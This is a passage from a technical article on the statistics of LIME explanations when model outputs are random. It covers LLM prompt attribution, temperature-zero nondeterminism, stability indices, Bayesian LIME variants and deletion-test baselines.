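The other scalarizers use only text. The model answers the altered prompt, and the scalarizer compares the new answer with the original. *Sim* measures the similarity of the two answers' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning), and *BERT* does the same token by token. *BART* and *SUMM* use a second model to compute how probable the original answer is given the new one. *Log NLI* uses a model that estimates whether one text implies the other.

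Different scalarizers can give different explanations. The rankings from *BERT* and *SUMM* had an average correlation of 0.75 for one model and dataset and 0.83 for another, and those from *Log Prob* clearly differed from the rest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend *Log Prob* when it is available, because its explanations did well whichever scalarizer they used for the evaluation. However, when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations from the LIME variant, 62.5% preferred *BERT* and 29.5% preferred *Log Prob*, though these preferences show which explanations people find convincing rather than which are correct.

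### Three targets

LIME could explain the probability of one fixed answer, the average similarity of new answers to that answer, or the share of answers that give a certain label. Suppose the prompt is "Is this mushroom safe? It is sold in supermarkets. Answer in one word." and the model answers "Yes". The table shows the probabilities of the model's possible answers.

| Prompt | "Yes" | "Yes, you can eat it." | "No" |
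|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Without "Answer in one word" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Without "It is sold in supermarkets" | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Suppose also that a similarity scalarizer gives the three answers scores of 1, 0.7 and 0.6. The next table shows how far each target falls when the user deletes one of the sentences.

| What LIME explains | "Answer in one word" | "It is sold in supermarkets" |
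|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact answer "Yes" | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Average similarity to "Yes" | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Share of answers that mean yes | 0 | 0.55 |

The formatting instruction matters more than the evidence by the first two measures and doesn't matter at all by the third. All three results are correct, but only the third shows what made the model call the mushroom safe. The first would suit a user who wants to know why the model produced this exact wording.

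Altered prompts can also produce answers that fit no label. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that changing the input can trigger refusals, especially if the text becomes unnatural. A refusal lowers the share of "yes" without raising the share of "no", so counting refusals separately is worthwhile. Fluent replacements, like those of Mihaila and colleagues, might trigger fewer refusals.

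### Long prompts

To save queries, MExGen first explains whole sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and runs the explanation again. Its LIME variant, C-LIME, uses ten altered prompts per unit of text and removes at most three units at a time.

At 10 queries per unit, explaining every word of an article with 30 sentences of 20 words each would take 6,000 queries, while explaining the sentences takes 300. If the user then splits the top three sentences into four phrases each, the second stage has 39 units (27 sentences and 12 phrases) and takes 390 queries, for a total of 690.

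C-LIME has no penalty and keeps every unit, so within a stage its coefficients are linear in the scores. But the scores also determine which sentences MExGen splits. If the outputs are random, two runs may split different sentences, and their explanations will have different units. The user can prevent this by choosing the sentences once and splitting the same ones in later runs.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the explanations by deleting the text each method ranked most important and measuring how far the score fell. They used 100 articles from each of two news summarization datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and 200 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for the first 20% of tokens, where higher is better. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values using nearby units, and leave-one-out deletes one unit at a time.

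| Dataset and model | C-LIME | Partition SHAP | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 14.7 | 10.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 13.5 | 9.7 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 |

C-LIME did better than Partition SHAP in all five tests, though sometimes only slightly. Some of this advantage probably comes from dividing the text into sentences and phrases rather than from the LIME fit, since leave-one-out uses the same kind of units and also beat Partition SHAP in three of the tests.

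### When token probabilities remove the noise

If a model answers "yes" or "no" immediately, a single forward pass gives the probability of each, so the user doesn't need to sample. A longer fixed answer doesn't require sampling either, because one pass over the prompt and the answer gives the probability of every token. In both cases, LIME can treat the model as almost deterministic. If the model can express a label in several ways, the user has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings, which is practical only if there are few of them.

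The probabilities also have to be computed at the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours more probable tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, the model will pick the first 84% of the time at temperature 0.5. An explanation of the 0.7 would then describe a different function from the one that produces the answers.

Many commercial models don't return the probabilities that *Log Prob* needs. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) works around this by querying the closed model only once. A smaller open model then computes the probability of that fixed answer after each altered prompt. This removes the sampling noise, but the explanation describes the smaller model.

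RoPE-LIME has been compared with gSMILE, a LIME-style method that generates a new answer for every altered prompt. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) acknowledges that small changes to a prompt can change the output disproportionately, which makes the explanations less stable. On 50 questions in which people had marked the five most influential words, RoPE-LIME with Qwen-8B had an average AUC of 0.56, while gSMILE with GPT-4o-mini had 0.43, which is worse than chance. Because the score measures agreement with people, it can't show whether Qwen-8B responds to the prompt in the same way as GPT-4o-mini.

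*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not query the model at explanation time. Rezaee and colleagues collect 20,000 prompts and answers from the model and train a network to score how well the sentences of a prompt and an answer fit together. A second network learns from those scores to pick out the influential prompt sentences. Training takes about 30 hours, and each explanation then takes one pass through the second network. Rezaee and colleagues describe the explanations as observational rather than causal. An explanation may pick out sentences that usually go with such an answer, even if deleting them would not change it.

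### Models that reason before they answer

Token probabilities don't remove the noise if the model writes a reasoning text $r$ before its answer $a$. The probability of the answer is then an average over all possible reasoning texts:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r).$$

There are far too many possible reasoning texts to sum over, so the user has to sample them. The average over these texts has the same form as the posterior mean prediction, with reasoning texts in place of posterior draws, although the model's weights stay fixed.

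Suppose 72% of the reasoning texts lead to a 0.95 probability of "yes" and the rest lead to 0.05. The overall probability of "yes" is about 0.70, but a user who reads the token probability after one reasoning text will see either 0.95 or 0.05. Averaging these probabilities over several runs is slightly better than counting the answers, because the variance per run is 0.16 instead of 0.21. The gain is small because the reasoning nearly settles the answer, and it would be larger if the reasoning left the answer open.

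One shortcut avoids sampling by keeping the original reasoning text and altering only the prompt, but LIME then explains the probability of the answer given that fixed reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the mushroom is safe", the probability of "yes" will stay close to 1 whichever sentence LIME deletes from the prompt. The coefficients will be close to zero, even for a sentence that led the model to write that reasoning.

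The other shortcut is to apply *Log Prob* to the reasoning and the answer together. If the reasoning has 499 tokens and the answer has one, the answer contributes 1/500 of the average, so the explanation will mostly describe the wording of the reasoning.

### Counting sampled labels

If the user can see only the model's text, the simplest approach is to sample several answers to each altered prompt and give LIME the share with the chosen label. For a label with probability $p$, the standard error of the share in $T$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. With $p=0.7$ and $T=10$, this is 0.145.

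Each call samples its own tokens, so the fresh-draw formula applies and most of this noise averages out across prompts. With 200 altered prompts, each unit present in a random half of them, and a probability near 0.7 for every prompt, the coefficient error is about $2\times0.145/\sqrt{200}=0.02$. This error is small enough to detect the effect of 0.55 in the mushroom example, but too large to rank two sentences whose effects differ by 0.01. As with other fresh draws, it would be better to use the 2,000 calls on 2,000 different prompts, if the text is long enough to provide them.

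Deleting only a few units at a time, as C-LIME does, keeps the prompts closer to the original but makes the coefficients noisier. If each unit is missing from a tenth of the 200 prompts instead of half, the coefficient error rises from 0.02 to about 0.034.

Taking the log of a sampled share creates two further problems. The first is bias. If $\hat p$ is the share in $T$ samples, and $Tp$ is not too small,

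$$\mathbb E[\log\hat p]\approx\log p-\frac{1-p}{2Tp}.$$

With ten samples, the bias is about −0.02 at $p=0.7$ and −0.1 at $p=0.3$. LIME would therefore tend to overstate the effect of a sentence whose removal lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.3. Using more altered prompts wouldn't reduce the bias, which depends on the number of samples per prompt.

The second problem is that the log of zero is minus infinity. If 100 of the altered prompts each have a label probability of 0.3, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will never produce the label in ten samples, and LIME can't fit a surrogate to an infinite value. A common fix is to add half a count to both the label and the other answers, so that zero out of ten becomes 0.5/11. But the estimated log probability can then never fall below −3.1, so a probability of 0.001, whose log is −6.9, is estimated as about 0.05.

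Averaging log probabilities over reasoning texts is also misleading. In the example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the average log probability corresponds to a probability of 0.42, not 0.70. The plain share avoids these problems because its expected value is exactly $p$ for any number of samples.

### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so its answers should be repeatable. But if the deployed model samples its answers, LIME is then explaining a different function, as it does when hard labels replace a classifier's probabilities. For one-word answers, a deletion that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.60 does not change the output, but one that lowers it from 0.52 to 0.48 does.

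Even at temperature zero, the answers aren't fully repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The main cause is that a server processes many users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When Thinking Machines rewrote the operations to use the same order for any number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without it.

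Long outputs are more vulnerable, because one changed token can alter everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On competition mathematics problems, a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations, compared with about 2 for a similar model that didn't reason. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed the variation on those problems.

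Whether this variation affects LIME depends on the scalarizer. In the Thinking Machines test, all 1,000 texts had the same first 102 tokens, so a label at the start of the answer would never have changed. In a coding experiment from *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), the leading models' programs differed in details such as variable names, but the measured outcome stayed the same.

Labels do sometimes change, though. When *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) ran a labelling task twice at temperature zero, the two runs agreed on 93% to 97% of labels. If two runs disagree on 5% of yes-or-no labels, the average variance of a label is 0.025. If the changes are also independent across prompts, 200 balanced prompts with one answer each give a coefficient error of about 0.022, roughly the same as sampling ten answers per prompt at $p=0.7$.

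A model's answers to altered prompts may be less repeatable than its answers to ordinary ones. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, the variation that remains at temperature zero occurs only when two options are nearly tied. Deleting the main evidence from a prompt is likely to make such near-ties more common.

Token probabilities also vary between runs, but the effect on LIME is smaller. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times and found noticeable variation mainly in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) sent the same requests twice to five hosted decision models, which return the probability of each option without writing any text. The average change in probability ranged from zero to 0.039 across the models. Even for the least repeatable model, the coefficient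 error would be only about 0.005 with 200 balanced prompts and one call each.

Some models can't be run at temperature zero. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject the temperature setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it, according to documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). A program that sets the temperature to zero may therefore still be explaining sampled answers, and the only way to find out is to send the same prompt several times.

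## What do fidelity and stability scores measure when outputs are random?

If the model makes a fresh random draw for each query, the noise lowers R-squared even when the explanation is correct. R-squared can be perfect when all queries share the same draws, although the explanation then describes only those draws. Stability scores measure how similar explanations are between runs, so anything that keeps the runs alike, such as a strong penalty or a fixed seed, raises them. To interpret either score, the user has to measure the model's noise separately.

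### The ceiling on R-squared

Over the perturbed inputs, the variance of the posterior mean prediction has two parts: $L$, which the best linear surrogate explains, and $M$, its misfit. With fresh draws, an average of $T$ passes adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2/T$. No surrogate can predict this noise from the features, so with many perturbed inputs

$$R^2=\frac{L}{L+M+\sigma^2/T}.$$

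The table uses $L=0.02$, $M=0.005$ and $\sigma^2=0.04$.

| Passes per input | R-squared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| No noise | 0.80 |

The expected coefficients are the same in every row. Using more perturbed inputs makes the coefficients more precise but doesn't raise the ceiling on R-squared. With 100,000 balanced inputs and one pass each, the error of each coefficient would be only about 0.001, but R-squared would still be 0.31.

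A user can tell whether noise or misfit causes a low score by running the model a second time on the same inputs. The correlation between the two sets of outputs is $(L+M)/(L+M+\sigma^2/T)$, which is 0.385 for one pass. Dividing the R-squared of 0.308 by this correlation gives 0.80, the R-squared without noise.

With few perturbed inputs, R-squared can also be too high, because the surrogate fits the noise. An unpenalised surrogate with 20 features, fitted to 50 random numbers, has an expected R-squared of 0.41. Scoring the surrogate on held-out perturbed inputs avoids this.

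With shared draws, the noise term disappears because LIME is fitting one fixed function. Suppose adding a word raises the output from 0.3 to 0.7 in half of the posterior draws and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 in the other half. The posterior mean prediction is 0.5 either way, so its coefficient is zero. With 1,000 perturbed inputs, half of them containing the word, LIME gives these results:

| Draws | Coefficient | R-squared |
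|---|---|---|
| One shared draw | 0.4 or −0.4 | 1 |
| Fresh draws, one pass each | 0, with an error of about 0.013 | About 0 |

The surrogate describes the single draw exactly, so an R-squared of 1 is correct for that draw, but it is misleading for a user who wants to explain the posterior mean. Averaging ten shared draws keeps R-squared at 1, unless the draws split evenly, but the coefficient is still typically wrong by about 0.13.

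### Two stability indices

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two scores for repeated runs on the same input. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares the selected features. If each of $m$ runs selects $p$ features, and $F_a$ is the set from run $a$, then

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p},$$

usually multiplied by 100. Two lists of five that share four features score 80, compared with 67 on the Jaccard index. The baseline depends on the number of features: choosing seven out of 20 at random gives an average of 35, and keeping all the features always gives 100.

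The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares coefficients across runs. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each selected feature's coefficient in every run. For each feature, it calculates the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages this share over the features. The width of the intervals depends on the surrogate's residuals, the gaps between its outputs and the model's.

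With fresh draws, noise makes the coefficients vary more but also widens the intervals. Two intervals of the correct width overlap about 99.4% of the time, because they separate only when the coefficients differ by more than 2.8 standard deviations of their difference. A model whose coefficients vary by 0.1 between runs can therefore get the same CSI as one whose coefficients vary by 0.001.

Noise can even raise the CSI. Suppose each run uses one shared posterior draw, a coefficient varies by $\tau=0.05$ between draws, the surrogate's typical misfit is 0.1, and there are 1,000 balanced inputs. The intervals reflect only the misfit, so 27% of pairs overlap. If the user replaces the probabilities, all near 0.7, with sampled yes-or-no labels, the coefficient's standard deviation rises from 0.050 to 0.058, but the intervals become almost five times as wide and the CSI rises from 27 to 84.

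The CSI can also be too low because its variance formula counts every perturbed input, including those with almost no weight. If 50 of 1,000 inputs share nearly all the weight equally and the errors are the same size everywhere, the intervals are about 4.5 times too narrow, and only 46% of pairs of intervals overlap. A wider kernel corrects this, so part of the kernel's effect on the CSI may come from the formula rather than from the explanations.

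Visani and colleagues applied the indices to a boosted-tree model of Italian loan data, running LIME ten times per setting. Both indices were high in one setting. In another, they revealed instability caused by a poor choice of kernel width and penalty. The model was deterministic, so they did not test the indices on noisy outputs. They also acknowledge that explanations with high indices may still approximate the model poorly.

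### OptiLIME

A straight line fits a small neighbourhood better than a large one, but a small neighbourhood gives less stable coefficients. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) automates this trade-off. The user chooses a target R-squared, $\tilde R^2$, such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. It maximises a function that equals $R^2$ below the target and $2\tilde R^2-R^2$ above it, which peaks when $R^2$ equals the target.

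The OptiLIME paper demonstrates the method on a one-feature curve and on a model that predicts mortality from the medical data of 14,407 people. It shows explanations for two people. For one of them, OptiLIME needed a narrower kernel to reach a fidelity score of 0.9, and the stability indices were low. Each search for a kernel width took about two minutes.

OptiLIME relies on R-squared falling steadily as the kernel widens. Fresh noise breaks this pattern because the model's mean output hardly varies in a narrow neighbourhood, so most of the variation in outputs is noise and R-squared is low. Suppose the mean output near the input is $x+x^2$, and the perturbed inputs are normally distributed around $x=0$ with standard deviation $s$. Then $L=s^2$ and $M=2s^4$. The table adds noise with a variance of 0.01.

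| Neighbourhood width $s$ | R-squared without noise | R-squared with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

With noise, no width reaches a target of 0.9. If the target is 0.7, widths of 0.16 and 0.43 both match it exactly, so the search could return either. Averaging 100 passes per input would almost restore the noise-free scores.

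Visani and colleagues also recommend removing LIME's ridge penalty. They argue that the penalty is unnecessary because the outputs lie exactly on the model's surface and so contain no noise, and they show that the default penalty distorts the coefficients when the kernel is narrow. The argument about noise fails when outputs are random, but the recommendation usually still holds. For a coefficient of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.006, shrinking it by about 0.1% minimises the expected squared error. A larger penalty helps only when the noise in a coefficient is comparable to its size.

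### Stability without faithfulness

A strong penalty makes any explanation more stable. With 1,000 balanced inputs of equal weight, a ridge penalty of 250 halves every coefficient and its variation between runs. If deleting a word lowers the output by 0.2, LIME estimates the effect as 0.1. An even larger penalty would bring every coefficient closer to zero in every run.

A wide kernel can give the wrong sign. Suppose the mean output is $0.1(x^3-x)$, the input is $x=0$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The true slope is −0.1. With 1,000 normally distributed perturbed inputs and fresh draws, LIME gives these coefficients:

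| Neighbourhood width $s$ | Expected coefficient | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.097 | 0.032 |
| 0.7 | +0.047 | 0.011 |

The wide neighbourhood is about three times as stable, but its coefficient mostly reflects the rising parts of the curve on either side of the input.

Fixing every seed makes all the runs identical, which raises both the VSI and the CSI to 100. Reusing one stored set of posterior draws in every run has a similar effect, because the indices then leave out the variation that a new set would cause.

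### BayesLIME's intervals

BayesLIME, introduced by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, reports a credible interval for each coefficient. It models the black box's output as

$$f(z)=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{v}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

where $\phi$ holds the coefficients, $\pi_x(z)$ is the proximity weight and $v$ is an unknown variance. Its central estimate of $\phi$ is the same as LIME's ridge explanation with a penalty of 1, so the intervals add information without changing the coefficients.

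Slack and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as the mismatch between the explanation and the black box. With fresh draws, the gap between an output and the surrogate also contains noise, so in the R-squared example $v$ would be about 0.045 instead of 0.005. BayesLIME also scores an explanation by the probability density of $\varepsilon$ at zero. This score would fall from about 5.6 to 1.9, although the expected coefficients are unchanged.

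The variance also determines how many queries BayesLIME requests. After $S$ initial queries, it estimates that the user needs

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

more for a 95% interval. Here $s^2$ is the weighted mean squared error so far, $\bar\pi$ is the average proximity weight, and $W$ is the target width, which in this formula is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. For $W=0.02$ and equal weights, the example needs 192 queries in total without noise and 1,729 with it. This increase is appropriate, because noisier outputs do require more queries.

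With fresh draws and similar weights, the interval is about right for the posterior mean's coefficient. With very unequal weights, it can be too narrow, for the same reason that the CSI's intervals can be. BayesLIME assumes that errors are smaller near the original input, which is reasonable for errors from misfit but not for noise that is the same everywhere.

With shared draws, the interval leaves out the disagreement between posterior draws. Slack and colleagues prove that its width shrinks to zero as the number of queries grows, but the coefficient then approaches its value for the draws in use. The table shows how often a 95% interval would contain the posterior mean's coefficient with one shared draw, $\tau=0.05$ and a typical misfit of 0.1.

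| Perturbed inputs | Half-width of interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.039 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 6% |

Slack and colleagues computed BayesLIME's 95% intervals from 100 perturbed inputs and checked how often they contained the coefficients estimated from 10,000. Coverage ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% across two tabular datasets, four ImageNet classes and seven handwritten digits. The models were deterministic and the "true" coefficients came from LIME itself, so the result shows that the intervals measure sampling error well, but not that LIME's coefficients are faithful.

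A user study compared BayesLIME's quality score with ordinary fidelity. For each of 15 handwritten digits, the researchers generated explanations with different numbers of queries, chose the best one by each score, and hid the pixels that the chosen explanation ranked highest. The 31 participants misidentified 30.7% of the digits when the explanations were chosen by BayesLIME's score, compared with 25.7% when they were chosen by fidelity. This suggests that the explanations chosen by BayesLIME's score were better at identifying the pixels people use to recognize digits, but the network may use different pixels.

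### Choosing queries with EAGLE

BayesLIME can also choose its queries by "focused sampling", which favours perturbed inputs where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. On pictures of French bulldogs, the quality score levelled off within a few hundred queries with focused sampling, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, point out that focused sampling ignores how close a candidate is to the original input. Their method, EAGLE, picks the candidates with the highest values of

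$$\pi_x(z)\,z^\top V z,\qquad V=(Z^\top WZ+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The term $z^\top Vz$ is large when querying $z$ would provide information about poorly known combinations of coefficients. The paper proves that, under its linear model, querying the $z$ with the highest value gives the largest expected reduction in uncertainty of any single query.

The formula contains no model outputs. EAGLE can therefore choose one set of perturbed inputs and use it for every posterior draw, which preserves the ridge identity. Focused sampling doesn't guarantee this, because its selection probabilities depend on the surrogate's residuals.

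Chugh and colleagues compared the methods on 50 inputs from each of six datasets, using 500 queries per explanation for EAGLE. The table shows the average Jaccard index for the top five features across repeated runs. Tilia is a variant of LIME that fits a decision tree.

| Dataset | LIME | GLIME | BayesLIME | Tilia | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.635 | 0.770 | 0.834 | 0.802 |
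| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.546 | 0.631 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.559 | 0.674 | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.785 |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.519 | 0.765 | 0.733 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.920 | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.825 |

EAGLE was the most stable method on four datasets and the second most stable on the other two, but it needs extra computation to choose its queries. A 500-query explanation on COMPAS took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. LIME could have made about 36,000 queries in the time EAGLE needed. EAGLE is therefore most useful when each query is slow or expensive, as with a large language model.

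The paper also reports D-efficiency, which measures how much the queries shrink the region of plausible coefficients. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to match the D-efficiency BayesLIME reached with 500. But D-efficiency depends only on $V$, so a given set of queries yields the same value for a deterministic model, a noisy one, and one that returns random numbers. Strengthening the prior also raised it, even though a stronger prior adds no information about the model. EAGLE's accuracy guarantee does allow for random errors but assumes the mean output is exactly linear.

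### BayLIME and prior knowledge

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, make LIME more stable by combining its coefficients with prior knowledge. For one standardised feature and equal weights $w$, the result is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\beta.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\lambda$ is the confidence in it, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ perturbed inputs, and $\alpha$ is one over the variance of the residuals. BayLIME's uncertainty is also about the surrogate's coefficient, which has precision $\lambda+\alpha wn$, so the uncertainty shrinks with more queries even when posterior draws disagree.

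In 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, BayLIME's feature rankings agreed more when its priors were stronger. Without prior knowledge, it was no more consistent than LIME. The prior improves consistency because it is the same in every run, so even a wrong prior has this effect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that discarding evidence without good reason is also a mistake.

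When BayLIME estimates $\alpha$ from the outputs, noise gives the prior more influence. Suppose the prior coefficient is 0.1, the estimate from 100 perturbed inputs is 0.3, and $\lambda=2{,}000$. With the misfit variance of 0.005 alone, the estimate gets 91% of the weight and the combined coefficient is 0.28. Adding the noise variance of 0.04 reduces the weight to 53% and the coefficient to 0.21. Relying more on the prior is sensible if it describes the same target function, but if it comes from a different one, such as the network with dropout off, the noise moves the explanation towards the wrong target.

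Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness against a known cause. They used traffic-sign classifiers with a backdoor, which makes a small pattern planted in the image trigger a chosen wrong answer. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such patterns. They scored each explanation by the Jaccard index between the area it highlights and the true pattern.

| Method | Score on BadNet backdoor | Score on TrojanAttack backdoor |
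|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| NeuralCleanse (the prior) | 0 | 0.150 |
| BayLIME (both combined) | 0.406 | 0.637 |

BayLIME improved on both of its sources, though only slightly on LIME. This result is stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement between runs, but it covers only models with one dominant cause.

### Deletion tests

Deletion tests measure how far the output falls when the top-ranked features are removed. Unlike R-squared, they don't depend on how well the surrogate fits. If each pass is a fresh draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the test averages $T$ passes on each version of the input, the measured drop has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/T}$. For $\sigma=0.2$, this is 0.28 with one pass, 0.09 with ten, and 0.03 with 100.

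Using the same outputs to choose features and to score them also biases the scores upward. Suppose a model ignores all 20 words of a text and its output has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the user deletes each word in turn and picks the one with the largest drop, that drop will average about 0.37. The average falls to zero if the user runs the model again to score the chosen word.

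Using the same posterior draw for the text with and without a word can reduce the noise in the measured drop. In classifier 2 from the earlier example, one word raised the output by 0.2 in both posterior draws, but one draw's outputs were always higher. The measured drop is exactly 0.2 if both versions of the text share a draw, but it has a standard deviation of 0.14 if each gets a fresh draw. If the word's effect differs between draws, the user needs to average over many shared draws.

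Tests that count changed answers also need a baseline. If a language model answers "yes" 70% of the time, two answers to the same prompt differ 42% of the time. Deleting an irrelevant sentence would then seem to change the answer in 42% of cases. Running the original prompt twice shows how many changes to expect by chance.

### Random baselines

Deleting almost any words can lower a model's output, so a large drop doesn't prove that the explanation found the right ones. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts. They then do the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the original prediction than the explanation's tokens do, so 50% is chance.

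One study tested attention and gradient explanations of seven language models on four English datasets. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation type had a win rate below 50%. Half of these were within five points of chance, so "worse than random" overstates how poorly many of them did, but the lowest win rate was 29.5%.

The result also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed tokens. For one Llama model on a dataset of logical inferences, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. They conclude that faithfulness itself depends on the method of removal. Another interpretation is that the two tests measure different things, because replacement adds new words that may compete with the ones that remain.

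They also compared their test with ERASER, an established benchmark that reports scores without random baselines, on 120 combinations of models, tasks and metrics for step-by-step reasoning. The results differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only ERASER's result was positive. ERASER's scores were often high because removing any text degrades the output.

An appendix reports results for LIME and three other methods on the language model BERT. On short film reviews, the tokens LIME selected did significantly better than random tokens for 11.4% of the texts, while the other three methods did so for none. On long film reviews, LIME's rate was zero and that of gradients was 57.4%. The zeros may be partly due to the significance test, because with 100 random sets of tokens the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the paper's correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts together, no text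 can count as significant unless at least 50 of them reach that minimum.

Random outputs push the win rate towards 50%. If the explanation's tokens preserve 0.1 more of the score than the average random set, and the random sets have a standard deviation of 0.1, the win rate is 84% without noise. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each pass lowers it to 63% when each set is scored with one pass, and to 77% when scores are averaged over ten. Symmetric noise can bring a good explanation's win rate close to 50%, but over many inputs it doesn't push the rate below 50%.

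### How much unfaithfulness can randomness explain?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness overlook this randomness. Many tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But one language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers advise against treating a single run as definitive. They also warn that a change as small as a missing comma can alter an answer, and that a model may answer from memory even after the relevant words are removed. Their position paper is about explanations that language models write for their own answers, and it doesn't measure how much randomness affects the tests.

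Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do measure it for two models. They asked 18 language models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

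$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%. But no explanation can score 100% if the answers are random. Suppose the most common answer to each question appears 90% of the time and accuracy without an explanation is 70%. A perfect predictor would then be right 90% of the time, gaining 20 of the 30 percentage points between 70% and 100%, for a score of 67%.

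To find this ceiling, the researchers sampled many answers to each question from two of the models.

| Model | Measured score | Ceiling | Measured score as a share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

Randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the measured unfaithfulness has other causes. The two models' scores are almost the same before adjusting for randomness, but Qwen's is clearly higher afterward. A comparison of noisy models can therefore change when each is measured against its own ceiling, as it can with R-squared.

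### A reporting protocol

A report on a LIME explanation of a random model should separate three kinds of variation:

- **Perturbation variation** comes from LIME's choice of perturbed inputs.
- **Output variation** comes from using a finite number of random passes.
- **Posterior variation** is the difference between the explanations of individual posterior draws.

The user can estimate them from one run of ridge LIME by saving every output instead of only the average. The outputs form a matrix with one row per perturbed input and one column for each of the $T$ passes. Multiplying each column by $S$ gives one explanation per pass, all based on the same perturbed inputs.

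With shared draws, each column belongs to one posterior draw, so the standard deviation of a coefficient across the columns measures posterior variation. Dividing it by $\sqrt T$ gives the output variation of the average. The same calculation gives the output variation with fresh draws, but the standard deviation no longer measures posterior variation because each column mixes many draws.

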